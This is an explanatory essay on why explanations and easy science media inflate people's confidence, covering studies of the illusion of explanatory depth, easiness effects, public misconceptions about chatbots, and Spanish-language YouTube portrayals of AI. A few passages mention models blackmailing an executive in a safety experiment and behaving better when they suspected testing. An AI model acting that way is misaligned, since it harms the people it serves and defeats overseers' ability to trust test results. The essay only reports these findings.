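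Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's "explanations" of its own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. They may still help a user think critically about the answer.

Elsayed and Verheyen found that ratings fell among the students who wrote explanations, as expected. Their prompt may have contributed to the drop by asking students to consider how the information in an answer is "selected, verified, and worded". A language model has no built-in step for verifying facts, so some students may have lowered their ratings because they couldn't describe one.

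The other 90 students read a university's warning against submitting text written by AI. It mentioned fraud, detection and the risk of non-existent sources, but did not explain how ChatGPT works. The students then rated their own understanding higher than before, which the researchers had not predicted. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because a student who learns that a chatbot can make up sources has learned something about it. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an AI podcast by listeners' self-ratings, since those ratings can rise after people hear about AI's dangers even if they learn little about how it works.

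The students who explained the technology became less sure that they understood it, but neither exercise changed how likely the students said they were to submit ChatGPT's text as part of their own work, or how acceptable they thought this was.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

According to the standard account of the illusion, a person who tries to explain how a zipper works discovers specific gaps in her knowledge of zippers and lowers her rating of that knowledge to match. If this account were complete, her rating for speedometers should stay the same.

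In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain one thing and then rate again how well they understood both it and other things. The ratings fell for all of them. Meyers's thesis reports the same pattern. After explaining helicopters or zippers, people said they understood speedometers less well than they had thought. They had not tried to explain speedometers, so they could not have found gaps in their understanding of them that way.

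Wilson and Marsh questioned the statistics in the 2023 article because the main analysis did not allow for differences between items, a limitation that Meyers and colleagues had discussed. They also wanted to compare explained and unexplained items directly, so they had 74 students rate twelve devices, explain six, and then rate all twelve again. Half the students explained one set of six and half the other, so the results did not depend on one set being harder.

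Ratings fell even further for the devices students had not explained. The published averages imply a drop of about 0.9 points for these devices and about half a point for the explained ones. The order of the tasks may account for some of this difference. Students always came to the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations, and may have been discouraged by then. Wilson and Marsh suspect that earlier failures lowered students' confidence.

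Meyers proposes a two-effects model in place of the standard account. When a person fails to explain something, she temporarily recognises gaps in her knowledge of it, and she also becomes less confident in her knowledge of most other things. The first effect should depend on how much worse her explanation went than she expected.

The best evidence for separating the two comes from the quality of the explanations. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade them and found that people whose explanations fell further short of their first ratings lowered those ratings more, but only for items they had explained. Wilson and Marsh had human coders count how often an explanation described one part acting on another. Students who described fewer of these links lowered their ratings more for the devices they had explained, but the number of links did not predict the drop for the other devices. The study had only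 74 students, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

The illusion can depend heavily on the choice of items. In one of Meyers's experiments, it disappeared when the set included common procedures alongside the usual items. Perhaps people feel less ignorant in general when they can answer some of the questions, but the experiment does not establish that this is the reason.

The model changes how researchers should read a fall in ratings. Suppose a viewer lowers her rating for chatbots from 5 to 3 after trying to explain them, and her rating for vaccines, which she never tried to explain, from 5 to 4. On the standard account, the two-point fall for chatbots reflects gaps she found in her knowledge of them. The vaccine rating suggests that one of those points may reflect a general loss of confidence. However, simply subtracting one fall from the other is risky, because the same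 calculation with Wilson and Marsh's averages would give a topic-specific effect below zero. Researchers who want to know how much she overestimated her understanding of chatbots need to grade her written explanation.

### Explanations about AI and explanations from AI

Chromik and colleagues brought the illusion into AI research before ChatGPT. They asked participants to imagine lending money through a website where an AI model predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model was tiny by today's standards, using only seven pieces of information and combining the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of simple questions about a borrower.

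Participants saw 16 loan requests with the predicted risks. Shading showed how much each piece of information had raised or lowered a prediction, as calculated by a method called Shapley values. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30% and one borrower's is 50%. The method divides the 20-point difference among the facts about him, perhaps adding 25 points for a bad credit record and subtracting 5 for a degree. These amounts add up exactly to the difference for that borrower, but a degree might count for more, or for nothing, in another case, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

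The researchers ran the study with 40 people whom they guided and observed, and then with 107 online workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined how well they understood the model as a whole. Seeing why the model made particular predictions had left them feeling that they knew how it worked in general. A viewer could make the same leap from one well-explained example in a video to AI systems in general, though the study's shaded table of loan requests is very different from a documentary.

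In later research, AI supplied the explanations. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on chatbots and the illusion, reports an experiment with 102 university students and four questions. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference poster that appears to describe the same experiment, gives "How do zippers work?" as an example question. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT the questions and got answers that the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received none. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

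The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who had received the same texts without the chatbot. Since the information was the same, the difference seems to come from how students obtained it. For instance, they may have read a chatbot's reply less carefully.

The wider gap could mean that the chatbot made the students overconfident at the start, or that they made ordinary predictions, wrote poor explanations and then judged those explanations honestly. The groups were small, averaging about 34 students each. The students were learning about things like zippers, so the experiment does not measure how well people understand AI itself.

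Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), whose work Zeveney and Marsh summarise, had people search online for explanations of one set of phenomena and then judge how well they could explain a different set. Searching made them more confident that they could explain the second set, although their searches had not covered it. The researchers suggested that people had confused knowledge available in the world with knowledge in their own heads.

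The chatbot experiment tested a narrower effect. Students rated their understanding of the same questions the chatbot had answered, so some extra confidence would have been justified. The search result is closer to Meyers's work, because searching raised people's confidence about subjects they hadn't looked up, and failing to explain something lowered it for subjects they hadn't tried to explain. People's ratings seem to depend partly on how knowledgeable they feel at that moment. A two-hour conversation between experts might affect a listener in the same way, but this is a guess, because listening to a podcast differs from both searching and explaining.

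No known study has used the full procedure on AI podcast listeners or AI documentary viewers. The closest work on video concerns physics. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that people who understand the visible part of a phenomenon may assume they also understand the mechanism underneath. Easy explanations can also make viewers more confident in their own judgement, which psychologists call the easiness effect.

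Researchers could adapt the procedure to podcasts fairly easily. They would randomly assign people to hear an episode about how AI works or one on another subject, and ask everyone before and after listening to rate their understanding of chatbots and of something unrelated, such as vaccines. Everyone would then explain how a chatbot produces an answer, and graders who did not know which episode each person had heard would score the explanations. If the AI group's ratings of their understanding of chatbots rose but their explanations were no better than the other group's, the episode would have increased their confidence without improving their knowledge of how chatbots produce answers. If the AI group also became more confident that they understood vaccines, the episode would have made them feel more knowledgeable in general.

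## How easy videos and podcasts raise confidence

People tend to become surer that they understand something when someone explains it to them clearly, though having to explain it themselves usually makes them less sure. This increase in confidence is part of the easiness effect, in which lay people find science more credible when it is easy to follow, trust their own judgement of it more, and feel less need to ask an expert. Psychologists first found the effect with written texts and have since found most of it in short animated videos.

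Some of the extra confidence is justified, because a person who has followed an argument can judge it better than one who got lost. But confidence can rise more than is justified. Someone might watch a clear three-minute account of the AI agent that went to the coin's old position, understand every word, and feel able to say whether far more powerful systems would fail in the same way. Specialists disagree about that, and the video hasn't given her what she would need to settle it.

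### Simple subjects and easy words

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two possible causes. One is that a viewer who finds an explanation simple may conclude that the subject is simple too, and that someone like her can therefore judge it. But the explanation may be simple only because the scriptwriter left things out. For example, a child could follow a cartoon of a chatbot picking its next word from a short list, but the model that produces the list may have billions of weights.

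The other possible cause is processing fluency, the feeling that a mental task is easy. People tend to judge a statement they can take in quickly as more familiar and more likely to be true. They may also take this ease as a sign that they know the subject well. Fluency could affect even a viewer who knows that neural networks are complicated, because it doesn't depend on what she thinks about their complexity.

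Both causes would raise the same ratings, so most experiments on the easiness effect can't separate them.

### A tabloid and a medical digest

In *When science becomes too easy*, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues tested the effect with articles journalists had published. As Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 German adults imagined a friend with a health problem who wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure, before reading an article about the research. Each person read four articles on different claims, two from sources for experts, such as the medical site Springer Medizin, and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid Bild. The researchers kept the articles' wording but hid their sources.

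Both kinds of article made participants more inclined to believe the claims, but the popular articles persuaded them more. The popular articles also left them more confident in their own judgement, though not completely confident, and less likely to say they needed an expert.

The effect also appears with real articles, not only with texts written by psychologists. But a tabloid reporter may leave out doubts as well as jargon, so participants may have responded partly to a stronger claim and not only to easier words. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by changing only the technical terms. Readers of the easier version still agreed more, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need for an expert.

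### Plain and technical cartoons

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar tested whether the same thing happens with video. They chose four published studies in social and political psychology, each with a scientific abstract for researchers and a plain-language summary for everyone else. They turned all eight texts into cartoons of about two minutes, with a narrator reading the text word for word. One technical cartoon, for example, illustrated statistical methods such as hierarchical regression, which the plain version left out.

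The 179 participants were university students in German-language programmes, with an average age of 25, and none were studying psychology. They were randomly assigned to watch either the four plain cartoons or the four technical ones. After each cartoon, they gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| What students rated | Plain cartoons | Technical cartoons | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
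| How comprehensible the summary was | 5.68 | 5.13 | g = 0.67 | Yes |
| How trustworthy it was | 5.16 | 4.56 | ηp² = 0.072 | Yes |
| Their ability to judge whether the study was right | 3.52 | 3.11 | ηp² = 0.028 | Yes |
| Their ability to decide without more information or an expert | 3.14 | 2.92 | ηp² = 0.010 | No |

Hedges' g measures a difference in standard deviations, so the plain cartoons scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher for comprehensibility. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the type of cartoon explains, after setting aside the effects of the other things the researchers varied. That share was about 7% for trust, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb, and about 3% for students' confidence in their own judgement, a small effect.

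Even after the plain cartoons, students' average confidence in their own judgement was 3.52, below the midpoint of the scale. They had become less doubtful but were still not sure. The researchers did not test what anyone had learned, so the result doesn't show that the extra confidence was excessive. Students found the plain summaries easier to understand and may have been better able to judge them.

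The students' answers about deciding alone are also reassuring, because researchers worry most that people will stop relying on experts. But Salzmann and colleagues suspect that the question made students cautious because it mentioned talking to an expert.

The plain cartoons didn't make students less curious either. On average, students rated their likelihood of looking for more, for example by reading the full paper or watching another video, at 4.18 after the plain cartoons and 4.02 after the technical ones (g = 0.13). They rated their likelihood of liking, sharing or commenting at 2.78 and 2.64, respectively (g = 0.12). Neither difference was statistically significant, and both ratings measure what students said they would do.

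### Why warnings have mostly failed

Before the cartoons, 77 of the students watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect, its causes and its possible harm, and suggested ways to resist it. The video made no detectable difference. Average trust was 4.75 among students who saw it and 4.90 among those who didn't (ηp² = 0.006). Confidence in their own judgement was 3.26 with the video and 3.33 without it, and their rating of their ability to decide alone was 2.99 and 3.03, with effect sizes below 0.001 for both. The video also didn't significantly reduce the gap between plain and technical cartoons.

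A stronger warning might work. These students watched at home, where nobody could check that they were paying attention. Other researchers have reduced different biases with half-hour training videos that included everyday scenarios. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because it was designed to detect medium-sized ones. The warning may also have created some false confidence, because it too was a clear and easy cartoon.

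Earlier warnings on texts had more success. When researchers added labels saying that independent fact-checkers disputed a text, readers trusted it less and were keener to consult an expert. Yet easy texts with a label still persuaded people more than difficult texts with the same label. For example, if readers rate an easy text 5 and a difficult one 4, a label that takes a point off both still leaves the easy text a point ahead.

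Telling readers that a topic was controversial or complex reduced the easiness effect but didn't remove it. If the effect arose only because people inferred that the subject was simple, a complexity warning they believed should have removed it. The remaining effect may therefore come from fluency. A presenter who says at the start of a documentary that AI is more complicated than it looks may help a little, but probably won't cancel the effect of an hour of clear narration.

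### Messages that fit what people already believe

In their 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues tested whether how easy a text is to read still matters when people already have an opinion. They chose 43 students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four short texts. Two gave a human cause for climate change, such as methane emissions, and two gave a natural one, such as cycles in the sun's activity. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and the other used everyday words.

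Students' agreement with the human-cause claims averaged 5.63 out of 7 after an easy text and 4.79 after a difficult one. For the natural-cause claims the averages were 3.16 and 2.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An easy text also raised students' trust in their own judgement, from 3.51 to 4.56 when they already believed the claim but only from 3.05 to 3.35 when they didn't. It made them less eager to rely on an expert too, but only for claims they believed.

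The study was small, and its evidence that ease mattered more with one kind of claim was borderline for agreement but stronger for confidence and reliance on experts. If the same pattern holds for AI, an easy-to-follow documentary about extinction would mainly make worried viewers more certain, and an easy-to-follow sceptical podcast would do the same for listeners who already think the danger is hype. Average belief might hardly change even as both groups became more certain. The rise in confidence at the Harvard event, where the audience was already worried, fits this pattern but has other possible explanations.

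Researchers have found that references and details of method, which can make a text harder to read, can also make it more credible to lay readers. They call this the scientificness effect. Salzmann and colleagues cite a direct comparison from 2023 in which these features raised credibility but plain language did not. They suggest that their own result was different because cartoons don't look very scientific, whatever the narrator reads out. A documentary can look scientific and still be easy to follow, for example by showing a professor in a laboratory who speaks in plain words.

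### Tablecloths, darts and aeroplanes

Watching someone do something can also make people think they could do it. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In one, 1,003 people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes on the first try, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some had watched a man do it once, in five seconds, and others had watched the same clip 20 times in a minute.

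The average rating was 3.12 after one viewing and 3.91 after 20. Among people who read written instructions, those who had a minute rated themselves 3.14 and those who had five seconds 3.01, which is not a significant difference. Extra time to think also made no difference.

The researchers then tested whether people had improved. People who had watched a dart hit the bullseye 20 times expected to score about 10 points more than people who had watched it once. But repeated watching did not make people better at darts, the moonwalk or an online game. Viewers had learned which steps to take but not how the steps felt. When people who had watched juggling then held the pins, they became less convinced that they had improved.

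*Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (Jordan, Zajac and colleagues, 2022) examined landing a plane, a skill that nobody could reasonably expect to learn from a video. Participants imagined that the pilot of a small plane had fallen ill and that they were the only person left to land it. Some first watched a silent film of a landing, which lasted under four minutes and didn't show the pilots' hands. A retired airline pilot who had trained others called the film "100% useless" as instruction.

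In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had seen the film rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who hadn't. An experienced pilot put the real chance of survival at 10% to 15%, so people were overconfident even without the film, and watching it made them more so.

A second experiment with 582 people found a smaller difference, 34 against 29. But when participants first had to say whether they could land the plane as well as a pilot, the film had no effect on either answer. The comparison with a pilot may have reminded them how much skill the task requires. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs another test.

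People who watched the film and people who didn't gave almost identical ratings of the expertise needed to land a plane, close to the top of the scale in both experiments. Viewers' extra confidence therefore can't be explained by a belief that the task was simple, which makes something like fluency more plausible. But the evidence for fluency is also indirect, because viewers didn't find the landing any easier to imagine on average.

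### From doing to explaining

These results apply only partly to documentaries about AI. Viewers can't learn how a dart feels by looking at it, but they can learn an explanation by paying attention, because it is made of words and pictures. After watching a documentary, they may therefore be right to feel better able to explain how a model learns.

*Semantic Context Produces Overconfidence in One's Ability to Perform Highly Specialised Skills* (Jordan, 2022), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment closer to watching a documentary. Jordan showed people a clip of a conversation in Danish, with or without English subtitles. Those who had subtitles were more confident that they could understand Danish in new situations. They seem to have mistaken the subtitles' help for their own ability. Similarly, a viewer who follows an argument about AI with a skilled presenter's help may overestimate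 her ability to follow the next one alone.

The closest match is an experiment that Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues describe in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*. A lecturer recorded two videos of the same one-minute script explaining a scientific concept. She faced the camera and spoke smoothly in one, and hunched over her notes and stumbled in the other. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but the two groups did about equally well on a later memory test. Those who saw the smooth version remembered only about half of what they had predicted, while the other group's predictions were close to accurate.

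### A little knowledge

If easy explanations raise people's confidence more than their knowledge, those who know a moderate amount might be the most overconfident. In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), Simone Lackner and colleagues found such a pattern in four large surveys covering 30 years in Europe and the United States. People with intermediate knowledge also had the least positive attitudes towards science.

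The surveys asked whether scientific statements were true or false and allowed "don't know" as an answer, but they did not ask how confident people were. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), an early version of the study, treats a wrong answer as a sign of misplaced confidence, because someone who knew exactly what they did and didn't know would either answer correctly or say "don't know". In 84,469 interviews across 34 European countries, each with up to 13 statements, wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores. The lowest scorers mostly said "don't know".

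Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Someone who guesses at all 13 statements will on average get six or seven right and the rest wrong, which is a middling score. Someone with 12 right can have at most one wrong. Guessers rarely score near zero, so the lowest scorers are bound to be mostly people who admitted that they didn't know.

The team also ran a new survey and used two direct measures of confidence, according to LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from the Lisbon physics institute that led the work. These measures confirmed the finding that confidence rises faster than knowledge.

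The surveys compared different people at one moment, so they can't show that learning a little made anyone overconfident. Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who led the research, told Nautilus that simplified science communication may be producing a society that is "not very knowledgeable, but very confident" (*A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*), though she called this a hypothesis. Testing it would require following people as they watched and learned.

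### Does a longer programme help?

A three-hour interview can include things a clip leaves out, such as the host asking for evidence, or the guest qualifying a claim or admitting to not knowing something. Technical sections may also remind listeners how much they would have to learn to judge the matter, as difficult texts seem to do. But people who leave early, as most of Michael Trazzi's podcast viewers do, will miss any doubts the guest raises in the third hour.

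Carpenter and colleagues expected a longer, more realistic lecture to reduce the illusion they had seen with the one-minute video. They made a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a real signal from noise. The lecturer never appeared on screen. Half the students heard her speak confidently, and the other half heard her hesitate and trail off. In the first experiment, both groups predicted a score of 62% on average. They scored 66% and 65%, so neither group was overconfident.

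Length may not explain that result, because the longer lecture also had graphics and no visible speaker. Students who watched a 31-minute lecture with the lecturer on screen thought they had learned more from a lively delivery than from a dull one, but their test scores were no better. Length alone doesn't seem to stop a polished speaker from making people overestimate how much they have learned.

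Long programmes may also make a subject familiar without making it clear. After several hours of interviews, a listener will recognise "alignment" and "black box" at once, and could mistake that ease for understanding. Kardas and O'Brien's experiments with repeated clips offer some support for this, although watching one trick 20 times in a minute is very different from following a long conversation. Their experiments are more comparable to hearing the same guest tell the same story on five podcasts.

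Seeing posts about a subject may not be enough to raise confidence, however. In *Scrolling to wisdom*, Ruzzante, Cevolani and Panizza (2025) asked 828 Italian adults how much they knew about six topics, including climate change and a disease of cats. Two weeks later, the participants scrolled through a mock Facebook feed with news posts on two of the topics, then rated their knowledge again. Their ratings rose for the topics in the posts, but not significantly more than for the other topics. Being asked about a topic may itself have made people feel better informed, or led them to look it up. Researchers who measured confidence before and after an AI podcast, without a comparison group, could mistake that kind of rise for an effect of the podcast.

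No known experiment has randomly assigned people to a long AI interview or a short version of it and compared their confidence and knowledge afterwards. The existing studies vary the speaker's manner, the wording or the number of repetitions, but not the length of the interview.

### Evidence from sound alone

There is even less research on audio. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz played people conference talks, and interviews from the American radio programme Science Friday, with either good or poor sound. Listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor. In the experiment with talks, 97 people watched extracts of two or three minutes on engineering and physics, according to USC Today.

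The Science Friday interviews are the closest this research comes to a podcast. The result fits the idea that people judge a speaker more harshly when listening takes effort, and it suggests that a good microphone makes a guest more credible. But Newman and Schwarz measured what listeners thought of the scientist and the research, not how confident they were in their own judgement. No known experiment has tested whether an easy podcast raises that confidence more than a difficult one on the same subject.

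## What popular media says about the inside of AI, and what the public believes

Listeners come to a podcast about AI with some idea of how a chatbot works, and that idea is often wrong. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the chatbot's replies in advance will interpret "nobody understands how AI works" differently from someone who knows they didn't. A programme's effect therefore depends on what its audience already believed as well as on whether its claims are true.

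### Claiming to understand and getting it right

In a Rutgers University survey in summer 2026, 59% of American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The average score on a test of twelve statements was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. The respondents took part online and were not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but small differences are still weak evidence.

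How 48% compares with guessing depends on whether respondents could answer "not sure". If they had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", guessing would average 50%. If they could also answer "not sure", a person could score 48% by answering only 60% of the statements and getting 80% of those right. The university's announcement mentions only "accurate" and "inaccurate". But respondents to the late-2024 wave could choose "not sure", as Schumann reports in *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence*, and the researchers may well have kept that option.

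Respondents to the 2024 survey judged eight statements, three of which were true. About 27% got two or fewer right, 51% got three or four, and 23% got five or more. Random guessing would have produced roughly 14%, 49% and 36%, so respondents did worse than chance. Some probably held firm misconceptions, but "not sure" also counted as a wrong answer. The scoring also rewarded suspicion, because anyone who marked all eight statements "inaccurate" would have got five right and been placed in the high-knowledge group.

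YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked Americans what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% chose "Large Language Model", while 18% chose a wrong answer and 48% said they weren't sure. About two-thirds of those who gave an answer were right. Admitting ignorance is good calibration, but the percentage of correct answers alone doesn't distinguish people who did so from people who answered wrongly.

The gap between 59% and 48% doesn't test the illusion of explanatory depth either, because nobody in the Rutgers survey had to explain anything and then rate their understanding again. The two overall figures also don't show that the people who claimed to understand scored badly. They would have averaged 81% if the other 41% had all scored zero.

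Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics. Even if the other 18% had scored zero, the 82% could have averaged no more than 60%, so they failed to answer at least four in ten statements correctly, on average. This is good evidence of a gap between perceived understanding and tested knowledge, although it doesn't show how their ratings would change if they tried to explain the basics.

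The wording of the question also affects how much understanding people claim. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. About six months later, Rutgers researchers found that 50% claimed to understand the basics. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, but people probably find it easier to say they understand the basics than to say they can explain how the models work.

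Americans' familiarity with AI has grown, but no one has shown that their knowledge has grown as fast. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that about half of American adults in February 2026 said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. No comparable series exists for quiz scores, since the Rutgers project expanded its quiz from eight statements to twelve. GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* reports that only 16% of 1,547 American adults scored above 60% on a 20-question quiz from before ChatGPT's release. The quiz's researchers reported that people's main source of information about AI was YouTube and social media.

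People who score high on tests of AI knowledge also tend to hold different opinions from people who rate their own knowledge highly. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans with high knowledge scores were more likely to accept that advanced AI is risky and to want heavy regulation. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert held views closer to those of low scorers, as did frequent users and people in the technology industry. These groups supported regulation but were more open to a role for the companies. The institute campaigns for regulation and has an interest in finding that informed people agree with it. Still, a researcher who measured knowledge by self-ratings could get the relationship between knowledge and opinion backwards.

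### A database, a script or a guess at the next word

Quiz averages don't reveal what people think happens inside a chatbot. The best evidence on that comes from a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. They published the full data, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?*

Most respondents (86%) correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer (39%) chose the best answer for how AI systems learn to write, which is that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

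People did worst when asked what an AI system does when it answers a prompt:

| What people thought the system does | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a human who writes the answer | 6% |

Random guessing among the four answers would have given each one 25%, so respondents chose the correct answer only slightly more often than chance. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% the database. Millions of people evidently use chatbots often without learning how these systems produce a reply.

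Some respondents may have chosen the database because many chatbots can search the web, and a user who sees links under a reply could reasonably conclude that the system looked something up. The answer is still wrong for these chatbots, because the model writes its reply word by word after reading the search results. It can therefore misreport a page that contains the right answer.

Mishra also reports that only 51% knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI, and concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know AI can make things up. That conclusion goes too far, because a student may have caught a chatbot inventing a book without knowing the technical term. Mishra also suspects that people trust chatbots too much because they believe chatbots look up answers in a database. This is plausible, but the number of people who answered wrong isn't enough to establish it.

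People's beliefs about how AI works could change how they hear warnings about it. Someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's rules would assume that a chatbot that blackmails an executive is following one of those rules, and that deleting the rule would fix the problem. To them, losing control of an AI would sound like carelessness by its programmers. Someone who pictures AI as a database may find it absurd that it could pursue a goal at all. No known survey has linked people's beliefs about how AI works to how dangerous they think it is.

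A correct answer about how language models work can also mislead people. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that developers first train these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but argues that people are wrong to treat this as a full account of what the finished product can do.

A viewer who has learned that chatbots are "just autocomplete" would score well on the Searchlight question but might still be wrong about whether these systems can do harm. If a user asks an AI agent to cancel her hotel booking, for example, the model predicts text in the form of an instruction to open the booking site. Software around the model recognises the instruction, opens the site and adds the page to the model's input. The model then predicts more text, perhaps an instruction to press "cancel", and the software presses it. The booking is cancelled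 even though the model has only predicted the next token at every step.

### How Spanish-language YouTubers define AI

Videos with titles such as "What is artificial intelligence?" could correct some of these mistakes. Padilla (2026), in *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, examined the content of popular ones in Spanish. Padilla started with 60,603 YouTube videos about AI from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 36,662 were in Spanish. Of those, 514 had the question in their titles, and Padilla analysed the captions of the 31 with more than 10,000 views.

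The creators mostly defined AI by comparing it with people. One called it "a machine capable of learning, reasoning, and making decisions like a human", and another with less expertise called it "something like a human being". Only a mathematics channel avoided the comparison, defining AI as a branch of mathematics. None of the 31 explained how AI differs from human reasoning.

Creators rarely explained how AI works, and when they did, they gave little detail. They mentioned neural networks but described them as imitating the brain, and one compared their learning to that of a baby, through "stimuli, reinforcement, and reward". That comparison leaves out next-word prediction, the stage in which a language model learns most of what it knows, before rewards are used. A viewer could probably watch all 31 videos and still choose the database answer in the Searchlight survey.

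Six of the 31 suggested that machines might rise up, including one in which AI takes over nuclear weapons. Padilla says alarmist stories are especially common, but the creators were also optimistic about work and tended to present job losses as relief from dull tasks.

Padilla suggests that creators copy each other's explanations, but the study did not trace who copied whom. It also covered only captions, not images, and did not involve viewers. In a Spanish survey published in 2023, 76% of respondents accepted a description of AI as technology that can make decisions, which matches the videos' usual definition. But some of the videos came out after the survey and can't have influenced it. Creators and the public may both have taken the idea from films or news. Counting phrases can't show whether human-like wording changes anyone's beliefs, so experiments are needed to test that.

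### Does nobody understand how AI works?

The Spanish captions contain several versions of the claim that nobody understands AI, and some are more accurate than others. In one video the creator says "we don't even understand what AI is learning or why it is learning it". The creator is partly right about what AI is learning, because nobody can list everything a large model has learned, although researchers can test for a particular fact or skill. The claim about why it is learning is mostly wrong, because engineers designed the training that makes it learn.

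Another caption, "we lack the capacity to comprehend or study it", is wrong that AI can't be studied. A researcher with access to the weights can record every number a model computes while it answers a question, change one of them and run the calculation again, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain. Dupont and colleagues were more careful in their 2024 poll report, writing that leading experts do not fully understand why transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, work as they do.

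The claim that nobody understands AI can cause alarm because people easily conclude that nobody can control it, which doesn't follow from a lack of understanding alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen its effects on patients. Developers likewise test models by watching their behaviour, but this works only if a model behaves the same way after the test. Unlike aspirin, a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and some models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment behaved better when they suspected this. Lack of understanding is therefore a good reason for concern when a model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour outside them, but a short clip may leave out that condition.

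According to Padilla, creators' remarks about opacity also contribute to a story in which AI "gains self-awareness". But if researchers can't tell what is happening inside a system, that isn't evidence that it has become conscious.

No known national survey asks people whether AI developers understand their own systems, so pollsters can't say how many people believe that developers don't, or which version of that claim they believe. A useful survey would ask separately whether the engineers who build a chatbot know what calculations it performs, whether they know how they trained it, and whether they can say what each part of it contributed to a particular answer. The accurate answers are yes, yes and only in part. Someone who answered no to all three would be wrongly applying a true statement about interpretability to the whole of engineering.

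### Grown models and built products

Dario Amodei, following Chris Olah, makes the related claim that developers grow AI models instead of building them. One of the Spanish creators puts it more dramatically: "it suddenly acquires skills that no one taught it". How true this is depends on which stage of development the speaker means, and Lin's account of those stages helps in judging it.

The claim best fits pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. The model learns rhyme and French spelling without anyone specifically teaching them, because they help it predict poems and French text.

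In the next stage, developers do teach the model, by training it on examples and ratings of good replies. If a chatbot declines to help with a burglary, somebody probably trained it to. Lin warns against thinking of this training as a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

The last stage is ordinary construction. Engineers write standing instructions for the model, add filters, connect it to search and other tools, and choose how it picks among likely words. They can read and edit all of this. These choices can make two chatbots with the same model behave quite differently.

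How a company can fix a chatbot's bad behaviour depends on whether the behaviour comes from its standing instructions or its training. If a chatbot starts insulting users because someone added "be brutally honest" to its instructions, an engineer who finds the line can delete it the same day. If the habit comes from training, there is no such line to delete, and the company may have to train the model further, then check that the insults have stopped and that nothing else has become worse. Warnings about loss of control mostly concern problems that come from training, and a presenter who says only that AI "is grown" gives viewers no way to tell which kind of problem a news story describes.

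The metaphor can also suggest that a chatbot keeps growing after its release. One caption describes humanity's greatest challenge as understanding "in real-time, how this technology is evolving". The technology does change quickly, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot may seem to learn about a user because the conversation is still in its input, or because the product saves notes separately. The company may also use the conversation to train a later model.

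### Can researchers read a model's thoughts?

Viewers may also hear the more reassuring claim that researchers can now read a model's thoughts. Progress in interpretability gives this claim some basis. The most direct approach is to look at neurons, the small units of a network that each combine many inputs into a single number. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could list the ideas a model was using by checking which neurons were active. Researchers call a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

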